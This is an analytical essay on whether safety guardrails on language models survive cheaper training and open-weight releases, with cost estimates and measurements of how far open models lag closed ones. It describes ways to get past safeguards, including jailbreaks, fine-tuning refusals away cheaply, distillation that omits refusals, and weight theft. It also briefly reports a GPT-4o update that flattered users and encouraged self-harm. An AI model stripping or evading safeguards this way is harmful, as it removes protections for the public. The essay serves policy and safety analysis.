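# Can safety guardrails on frontier language models be kept as training gets cheaper and unguarded models spread?

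## What are guardrails, and what exactly is claimed?

Guardrails are the measures AI developers take to stop their models from helping people do serious harm. These are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They reply to text with text, and can also write software or operate a computer. Developers worry most about requests where good advice could do great damage, such as how to obtain a dangerous virus or attack a computer network. In 2025 several developers released models with extra guardrails because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

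A common argument is that all this work can provide only temporary protection, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, models without guardrails will spread, and people refused by one model will use another. Judging this argument requires knowing where in a model each guardrail is, because its location determines who can remove it.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. Training sets these weights automatically. The developer gathers text from across the internet, cleans it and feeds it to the network, which predicts each next word. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.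 After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold much of what the text contained, from grammar to organic chemistry.

This main training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of dealing with a user. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Some examples show the kind of answer the developer wants. In other cases, people rate the model's own answers, and the training rewards the ones they rate highly. Fine-tuning does more than pre-training to shape how the model uses its knowledge, though most of that knowledge comes from pre-training.

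Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file private and lets users send requests to the developer's own servers, and open-weight if the developer puts the file online for anyone to download. Some arrangements fall in between, such as services that let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its weights.

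People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what most developers share. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers commonly withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and change the model. A licence that forbids harmful uses also offers little protection, because the developer has few ways to enforce it against someone with a private copy.

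### The layers of guardrails

Developers can intervene at every stage, and most combine several measures in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The earliest measure is filtering the training data. If a developer removes technical papers on dangerous viruses before the main training run, for example, the model is less likely to learn what they contain. Deciding what to remove from such a large collection is difficult. Filters make mistakes, they have to work in many languages, and a text that would help an attacker may help a vaccine researcher just as much. Computer security is especially hard to filter because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

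In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model after the main training run to decline harmful requests, usually by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. An input that gets a guarded model to do what it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. For example, a user might write the request in cipher or break a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Developers collect jailbreaks and train the model against them, and attackers then look for new ones. Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but does not remove it. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, compared Llama-2-70B with a copy whose refusals other developers had removed, and judged that the guarded version had the same capabilities but withheld them. Another technique, "unlearning", tries to suppress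 the knowledge itself after the main run, though the methods so far have often proved fragile.

The next layer consists of classifiers, which are programs separate from the model. One screens the user's request before it reaches the model, another screens the answer before it reaches the user, and either can block text it identifies as dangerous.

The last group of measures depends on the developer running the model as a service. A developer can check who its customers are, keep records, look for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal, and close accounts. It can also withdraw a version of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk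 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot withdraw those copies.

Publishing the weights therefore affects the layers very unevenly:

| Layer | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In what the model never learned | Stays, unless someone teaches the model the missing material |
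| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the download, but further fine-tuning can undo it |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | In software around the model | The user can leave them out |
| Account checks and monitoring | In the developer's service | Absent when people run the model themselves |
| Repair and withdrawal | On the developer's servers | Impossible for copies already in other hands |

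Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has a copy of the model. They are only a little more hopeful about the two layers inside the weights. They say a user can undo any model's guardrails with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make that laborious. They consider data filtering the more durable of the two layers, at least where it covers a whole field of science.

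A well-meaning company that runs an open-weight model can restore the outer layers of guardrails. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to do so with input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. The two companies concede that safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. The safeguards a business adds restrain its own staff and customers, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to add any.

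### Four routes to an unguarded model

An unguarded model is a capable model that never had guardrails or has lost them. There are four ways to produce one, and they differ greatly in what they require.

A developer can train a model from scratch without guardrails, but this is the expensive option because it requires a main training run.

Someone can also remove the guardrails from an open-weight model by changing its weights or internal workings, which is usually called tampering. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning Llama-2-70B to remove its guardrails at $200, whereas renting the computers to train the original model would have cost an individual about $3–6 million. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users unknowingly weakened a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes.

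The third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher may well be a closed model whose weights never leave the company. The developer can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data, and distillation does not copy the teacher's classifiers or account checks. Because it needs a teacher, distillation cannot by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing ones, but it can spread their capabilities.

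Finally, someone can steal the weights of a closed model. The thief then has the same control over the model as someone who downloads an open-weight one, but the stolen model may be more capable, and it won't have had the testing or data filtering that a developer might have done before a deliberate release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

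### The argument in numbered steps

The argument has been in circulation for several years, usually in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The cost of reaching any fixed capability falls over time.
2. So ever more actors can obtain a model with that capability.
3. Some of those actors will not keep guardrails on it.
4. Guardrails on one model do not restrain the users of another.

Hence the guardrails that developers put on their own models can delay misuse but cannot prevent it.

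For the first two premises there is a simple formal model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a sum of money *i* that a developer spends on computation for training. Hardware converts the money into a number of calculations, *H*(*i*), and training methods convert the calculations into performance, *A*(*H*(*i*)). So the performance a developer gets for its money is

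*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Chips and methods improve, so both functions rise from year to year, and the sum *i* needed to reach a fixed *p* shrinks. The three researchers call this the access effect. It amounts to the first premise and, as the price comes within more budgets, the second. They illustrate it with an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The same equation also implies that if *i* stays fixed, *p* rises. The richest developers therefore get more for their money too, and will tend to reach each new capability before anyone else, which is why the conclusion includes a delay. After a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability, others can prepare before it becomes widely available. Pilz and colleagues call this interval a critical period.

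The formula and the premise concern slightly different things. The formula predicts performance, a measured score such as accuracy at predicting the next word, while the argument is about capability, meaning what a model can do in the world. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the two and note that capabilities can appear abruptly as scores rise smoothly. They also warn that money for computation does not guarantee a strong model, because a large training run is difficult to engineer. So "can afford" and "can obtain" are not quite equivalent in the second premise.

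On the other hand, most actors will never need to train anything. Three of the four routes to an unguarded model reuse all or part of someone else's main training run. If one developer publishes the weights of a model with the relevant capability, everyone with adequate hardware gets that capability immediately, whatever training costs that year. So the argument could hold even if training stopped getting cheaper, as long as developers kept publishing weights. If nobody published or leaked weights, or allowed copying, the argument would depend entirely on the cost of training.

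The third premise is about people, and it needs only "some" actors. One may be enough, because a file can be copied without limit. The premise is plausible because, as Özcan and colleagues describe, without common standards for release, one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to publish. The fourth premise is true almost by definition, because a guardrail acts on a particular model or service. But it matters only when the other model is good enough for the purpose. If the alternatives are much worse, a refusal from the best model available still hinders an attacker.

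The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The first is that a capability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when it is cheap. Defences may improve in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use stronger models to find and fix the security holes that weaker models would exploit, but they are less confident about biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. The second assumption is that nothing outside the developers' own efforts, such as a law, interrupts the spread.

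People who accept much of this reasoning propose quite different policies. Gopal and colleagues held that even perfect guardrails would not survive the release of the weights, and proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for catastrophes and carry insurance against them. Dario Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies that his company, Anthropic, ever sought a ban on open weights. But he thinks powerful open-weight models carry more risk than closed ones, because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them. He asks for mandatory safety testing of all powerful models and action against industrial-scale distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

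### Three meanings of "kept"

Whether guardrails can be kept depends on what the word "kept" means, and disputes on the subject often slide between three senses of it.

In the narrowest sense, a developer keeps a guardrail if it continues to work on the developer's own model. For a closed model, this means that jailbreaks fail and the weights stay private. For an open-weight model, it means that people who have the weights cannot remove the guardrail for an amount they are willing to spend. In both cases, the definition concerns only one product, so the numbered argument has no bearing on it. A closed model could correctly refuse a request forever while an unguarded rival answered it.

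In a much more demanding sense, guardrails are kept only if every model with a given dangerous capability has one that works. A single exception means this condition is not met, and that exception may be a file on a private computer that no regulator knows about. If the argument's premises are true, guardrails cannot last in this sense.

In the third sense, guardrails are kept if they still make the total harm smaller than it would be without them. This is a matter of degree, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two senses. An unreliable guardrail on a very popular model might prevent a good deal of harm if most people with bad intentions are impulsive or unskilled and give up at the first refusal. Even a flawless guardrail might prevent almost no harm if the few people able to do serious damage are willing to seek out an unguarded model. A guardrail also reduces harm if it delays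 the spread of a dangerous capability by a year and hospitals or software makers use that year to prepare, even though the capability spreads in the end.

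## How fast is training getting cheaper?

The argument's first premise is that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability falls over time. Published estimates agree that it is falling but differ widely on how fast. Depending on which estimate is right, training a model that costs $100 million today will in three years cost either tens of millions of dollars or less than the price of a used car.

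Two trends drive the fall. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better training methods and data reach the same result with fewer calculations. Researchers usually call the saving in calculations algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from data. Suppose that each year a dollar buys *h* times as many calculations, and a given capability needs *a* times fewer. A training run that costs *C*₀ today will then cost, after *t* years,

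*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / (*h* × *a*)ᵗ.

Researchers know *h* fairly well. Most of the uncertainty is in *a*, and it compounds with every year of the forecast.

### What a dollar of chips buys

*Trends in AI*, updated by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, puts *h* at 1.49. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives the calculation. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, the researchers divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. A trend line through the twelve quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips, so a three-year forecast depends partly on when the next generation arrives.

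Epoch AI uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real training runs don't reach. It also uses purchase prices, whereas a small group would probably rent. Not everyone has the same choice of chips, either. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, offered about a third of the performance per dollar of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier, lower Epoch figure for the rate of improvement, about 1.3 times a year. Over three years, using 1.3 instead of 1.49 makes the final cost about 1.5 times as high, a small difference compared with the disagreement over *a*.

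### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers have to estimate *a* by comparing how much computation went into training models of similar ability from different years. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, gives a simple example. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much computation as GPT-3, released in 2020, yet the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Using the relationship between computation and scores among OpenAI's models, Ho estimates that the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

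The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date, which is false, as Ho now acknowledges. If the developers with the best methods also trained the largest models, the estimate is too low, and if they trained smaller ones, it is too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study.

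Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve another problem, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two and so cannot compare models far apart in time. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *s* depends on its training computation *F* as

*s* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

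where *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a fixed *s* falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168, which gives a saving of about 6 times a year.

The weak point is *k*. Separating the effect of computation from that of better methods requires models of different sizes trained in the same way, and Ho and colleagues had only twelve, from three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a yearly saving by a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20. With a lower *k*, extra computation seems to achieve less, so more of the observed improvement is attributed to methods. Allowing for this and the other uncertainties, the three families give a yearly factor anywhere from 1,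 which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a common index. At each score, he picked out every model that had used less computation than any before it, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores whose data he trusted more puts the factor at about 60.

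Scher's results range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times a year, depending on the level of capability. One reason is that a single inefficiently trained model can distort a trend line. The line with the steepest fall begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with what Scher believed was much less computation. Nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in training that week, so the steep fall partly reflects Grok 3's inefficiency.

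Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Grok 3 and one very large Llama model caused the high figures. Scher removed both and found that the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and test questions end up in training data. But he agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, and his forecast for the following year, about a thirteenfold fall, was not far from Scher's twentyfold one.

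Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what each number covers. The 2024 paper leaves out all improvements made after pre-training, while Scher includes many of them. Ho and colleagues also exclude models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which Scher includes. Scher's question is more relevant to the premise, because the argument concerns people who reproduce a capability after a leading developer has shown it. These people may well have help from existing models, for example through distillation. But Scher's figures leave out the cost of building those models, and without them the cheap copy might not exist.

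All these estimates rest on records of models that developers happened to build. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the recipes and collections. Better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. However, their largest runs used about a millionth of the computation that went into GPT-4, and some methods are useful mainly in large models. Careful selection of text may instead help small models more, because they have less capacity to spare for poor text.

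### What happens to a $100 million run

With *h* at 1.49 and *a* at 3, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. After three years, a $100 million run costs about $1.1 million. If training methods stopped improving and only the chips got better, it would cost about $30 million. The other estimates produce a very wide range:

| Basis for *a* | *a* | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 1 | $30 million |
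| Experiment with small models and public data | 1.57 | $7.8 million |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Combined scale of 38 tests, central estimate | 6 | $140,000 |
| Catching up, median | 16 | $7,400 |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60 | $140 |

The last row is hard to believe, and Scher does not claim it. His overall guess for catching up is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. He offers it for the next year rather than the next three. Ho guesses a factor of about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

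A few results have been priced twice, which allows a check that does not depend on estimating *a*. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year, from chips, methods and data combined. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues report that two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year. The price of the image classifier that dropped from over $1,000 to $5 fell by a factor of 3.8 a year.

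At these three rates, the $100 million run would cost between $2 million and $6 million after three years. That decline is slower than the standard estimate implies and much slower than the catch-up figures imply. The rates may understate the current pace, because all three cases involve models that were small by today's standards, and two are too old to include recent improvements in training after the main run. But they are based on prices that were paid or at least quoted, and they make it hard to treat the bottom rows of the table as forecasts.

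The formula also gives the time until the run's cost falls to a given level. Reaching $100,000 would take about 17 years with better chips alone, 4.6 years if *a* is 3, and a little over 3 years if *a* is 6. The last two estimates differ eightfold on the price in three years' time, but by only a year and a half on when it reaches $100,000. The date is usually what matters to anyone preparing defences. The price of training also limits what guardrails on open-weight models can achieve, because nobody needs to pay more to remove them than it would cost to train an equivalent model.

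### Gains that appear only at large scale

A more basic doubt is whether past savings can predict future ones. The 2024 paper estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for those gains by removing individual improvements from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested came to less than a factor of ten. Adding the gains other researchers had reported for improvements they could not test still left the total below 100.

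They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the transformer, on which today's language models are built. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach the lower of two performance levels, and 29 times less to reach the higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, far below that of the largest ones, gave an estimated 352-fold reduction for the early form of the transformer. A second change also mattered more in large models. In 2022 researchers found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Correcting the balance cut the computation needed by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

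They conclude that better methods have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones. They suggest that at the smallest scales, a decade of better methods may have cut training costs by less than a decade of better chips did. AI may therefore spread to hobbyists more slowly. But this would not obviously stop others from copying a capability that takes a large training run to reach, because they would also be training at the scale where better methods help most.

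Measured progress in training methods can continue even when the computation needed to reproduce a given model stops falling, which complicates the premise that training keeps getting cheaper. A developer can switch from the LSTM to the transformer only once. Suppose everyone had switched in 2018 and then built larger models without inventing anything else. Their methods would seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but the computation needed to reproduce any particular transformer would not have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year against one starting point and not at all against another. If most of the measured progress was of this kind, someone copying today's best model in three years might be closer to the table's first row than to its third.

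There are good reasons not to go that far. Ho points out that the study's LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, but its conclusions extend to models trained with 10²³. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than the recipes. And some recent savings cannot be due to either of the two big changes. Scher compares two models in the Qwen series from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. Both are transformers from well after 2022, but the newer one performs better and took about a tenth of the computation to train. Part of that saving is lost when people use the newer model, because it writes much longer answers and costs more to run.

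### What headline costs leave out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for about $5.6 million. Many readers took this as the price of competing with the leading American developers. OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and V3 at least matched it on standard tests. Taken at face value, the two sums imply costs fell about fivefold a year, slightly faster than the standard estimate.

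But DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is the number of hours the chips ran during V3's official training, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, the work of assembling the data, and any large run that failed. Nor does it include the additional reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous a month later. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Reports of GPT-4's cost may count different things, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

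Some of these omissions can be very large. Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning. Experiments are also expensive, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one, so developers have to test it at scale. The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning varies more. Scher believes that all the training after the main run took less than a tenth as much computation as the main run for most of the models he studied, though he names xAI's Grok 4 as one that used a lot.

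A pioneer has to pay for its failures, but a follower can skip many of them if the pioneer publishes what worked, and DeepSeek described its methods in some detail. The cost of the final run is therefore a less misleading estimate of what a follower would spend than of what DeepSeek spent. It is still too low, because the follower also needs enough suitable data and people who can manage a large run, and the formula leaves out the cost of both.

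### Cheap copies and an expensive frontier

The calculation so far assumes that better methods reach everyone. Pilz and colleagues assume the same in their basic model, then explain why this fails. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread only when they leak, staff change employers or someone else has the same idea. Some leading companies also design their own chips and can use them more cheaply than outsiders. A follower who got none of the new methods would benefit only from better chips and would face the $30 million bill. Most followers will get some of the methods, because several developers still publish their recipes and data.

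Falling costs also help the leading developers, because a fixed budget buys a more capable model each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, the counterpart of the access effect. In their example, a large company, a smaller company and an individual have budgets that never change. All three get more capable models over time, but their ranking by capability stays the same.

In reality the large company's budget grows too. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, and the cost of training by a factor of 3.5. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a frontier run today would spend about $4.3 billion on one three years from now. With *a* at 3, someone else could by then reproduce today's model for $1.1 million. Training is therefore getting cheaper for a fixed capability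 and more expensive for the best available one.

For guardrails, whether a model reaches a fixed capability usually matters more than the gap between it and the best model. Someone who wants help making a particular pathogen needs a model that is good enough for that task, even if a better one exists elsewhere. The gap matters more in computer security, where the defenders may have the stronger model. Pilz and colleagues add that a lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer do noticeably better.

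### Training a model and running one

The cost of running a model, as distinct from training it, is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between providers, the paper estimates that better methods account for a factor of about 3 a year. This matches the best-known estimate for training, but the two measure different things, and a developer can lower one cost by raising the other. For example, reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The paper cites an estimate that this improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though it makes each answer considerably more expensive.

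Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge, fell by more than ten times at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices per token can make a model look cheaper to use than it is, because a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens to reach the same answer.

Someone who downloads a finished model pays for little besides running it, because another organisation has already paid for the training. The running cost is often tiny compared with the harm that could result. Scher cites a study in which researchers used language models to write attacks on software, at a cost of about $24 per successful attack.

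## How far behind the frontier are downloadable models?

The argument's second premise is that ever more people can obtain a model with any given capability. Since most of them will download one rather than train it, the premise depends on how soon a capability that first appears in a closed model also appears in an open-weight one. This interval is the lag. Estimates for the best open-weight models range from about three months to about ten, mostly because researchers use different tests:

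| What the researchers compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index of many tests | October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Tests of long computer tasks | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Tests with public questions | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Tests of cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
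| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | August 2025 | a year or less |

Five of the eight come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings on the subject.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's general index combines scores from many tests, much like the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 3 months, or about 7 points. From January through May 2026, the average gap was 4 months, or 8 points.

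A single model's lag can differ from the average. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level between five and eight and a half months before its release. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

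Another reason to treat the four-month average with caution is that the true lag for 2026 may well be longer. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap of 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. It compared the 7-point gap of 2025 to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. Measured by the time between these OpenAI releases, the lag more than doubled, while the average rose only from 3 to 4 months. The two measures can differ because closed models improve in jumps.

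Tests with public questions probably also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can train on the questions. A 2026 comparison covered nine public tests and eight whose questions are at least partly private. For each test, the analysts measured how long after a closed model first crossed a given score an open-weight model did the same. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones, so public tests understated it by almost half. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

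The private tests also have two faults that could make the lag look longer than it is. Some testers run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and this may have helped its models reach high scores early. The method itself counts only gaps that have already closed. It measures the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, but can't show how long today's closed models will stay ahead.

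*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reaches the opposite conclusion about the trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. Because tests become outdated quickly, it uses different tests for each era.

In the first era, open-weight models needed well over a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek caught up in 8.5 months. The third is the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude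 that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the answer depends on which closed model marks the start of each. Six months is also well over half of 8.5. The two findings can both be true. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance and the others then work out how it was done, so the lag will seem to grow or shrink depending on when in the cycle someone measures it. Their experience also supports the suspicion that test scores overstate how well the followers are doing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

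### Dangerous skills and ordinary computers

The lag in dangerous skills matters more for guardrails than the lag in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI compared models on an index made only of cyber tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is longer than the one Epoch AI found for general ability, but close to the seven months it found for a harmless task, checking furniture assembly.

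A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. In another Epoch AI experiment, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model used these fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attack needed only one click from the user to succeed.

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its developer has the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of training for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its release. They estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Fable 5. Some models stay restricted for longer. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anyone preparing defences may therefore have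 several months more than the published lag, provided the developer shares what it knows.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 500 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card holds 24 or 32. People can rent larger machines, but the rental company may notice what they are doing. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

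Epoch AI has listed no newer estimate, but its later scores allow a rough update. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-weight model that would fit on a high-end gaming card after compression. It scored 144.9 on the general index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, scored 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. A lag of about a year still seems right, although compression would reduce the small model's ability somewhat.

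### How followers catch up

A follower already knows that something is possible, and often has a good description of how to do it. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later with scores not far behind. Followers also study finished models for clues about how they were trained.

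Developers of downloadable models still need computing power, but apparently much less than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. At the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $10 million, not counting research and failed attempts.

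The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, half a year of better methods would cut it by a factor of only about 1.7, so something else must explain the rest of the difference between the two models. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and a single pair of models can mislead, as Grok 3 showed. Moonshot may also have used better data or methods than average, or trained its model on the outputs of stronger models (distillation).

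In distillation, the developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and trains the student on the answers. The method works best for someone who has the teacher's weights. A language model gives every possible next word *w* a probability before it picks one, and with the weights one can see all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives *w* the probability *T*(*w*) and the student gives it *S*(*w*), training adjusts the student at each point in the text to reduce

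*L* = −Σ *T*(*w*) log *S*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all possible next words. *L* is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student thus also learns which other words the teacher considered reasonable.

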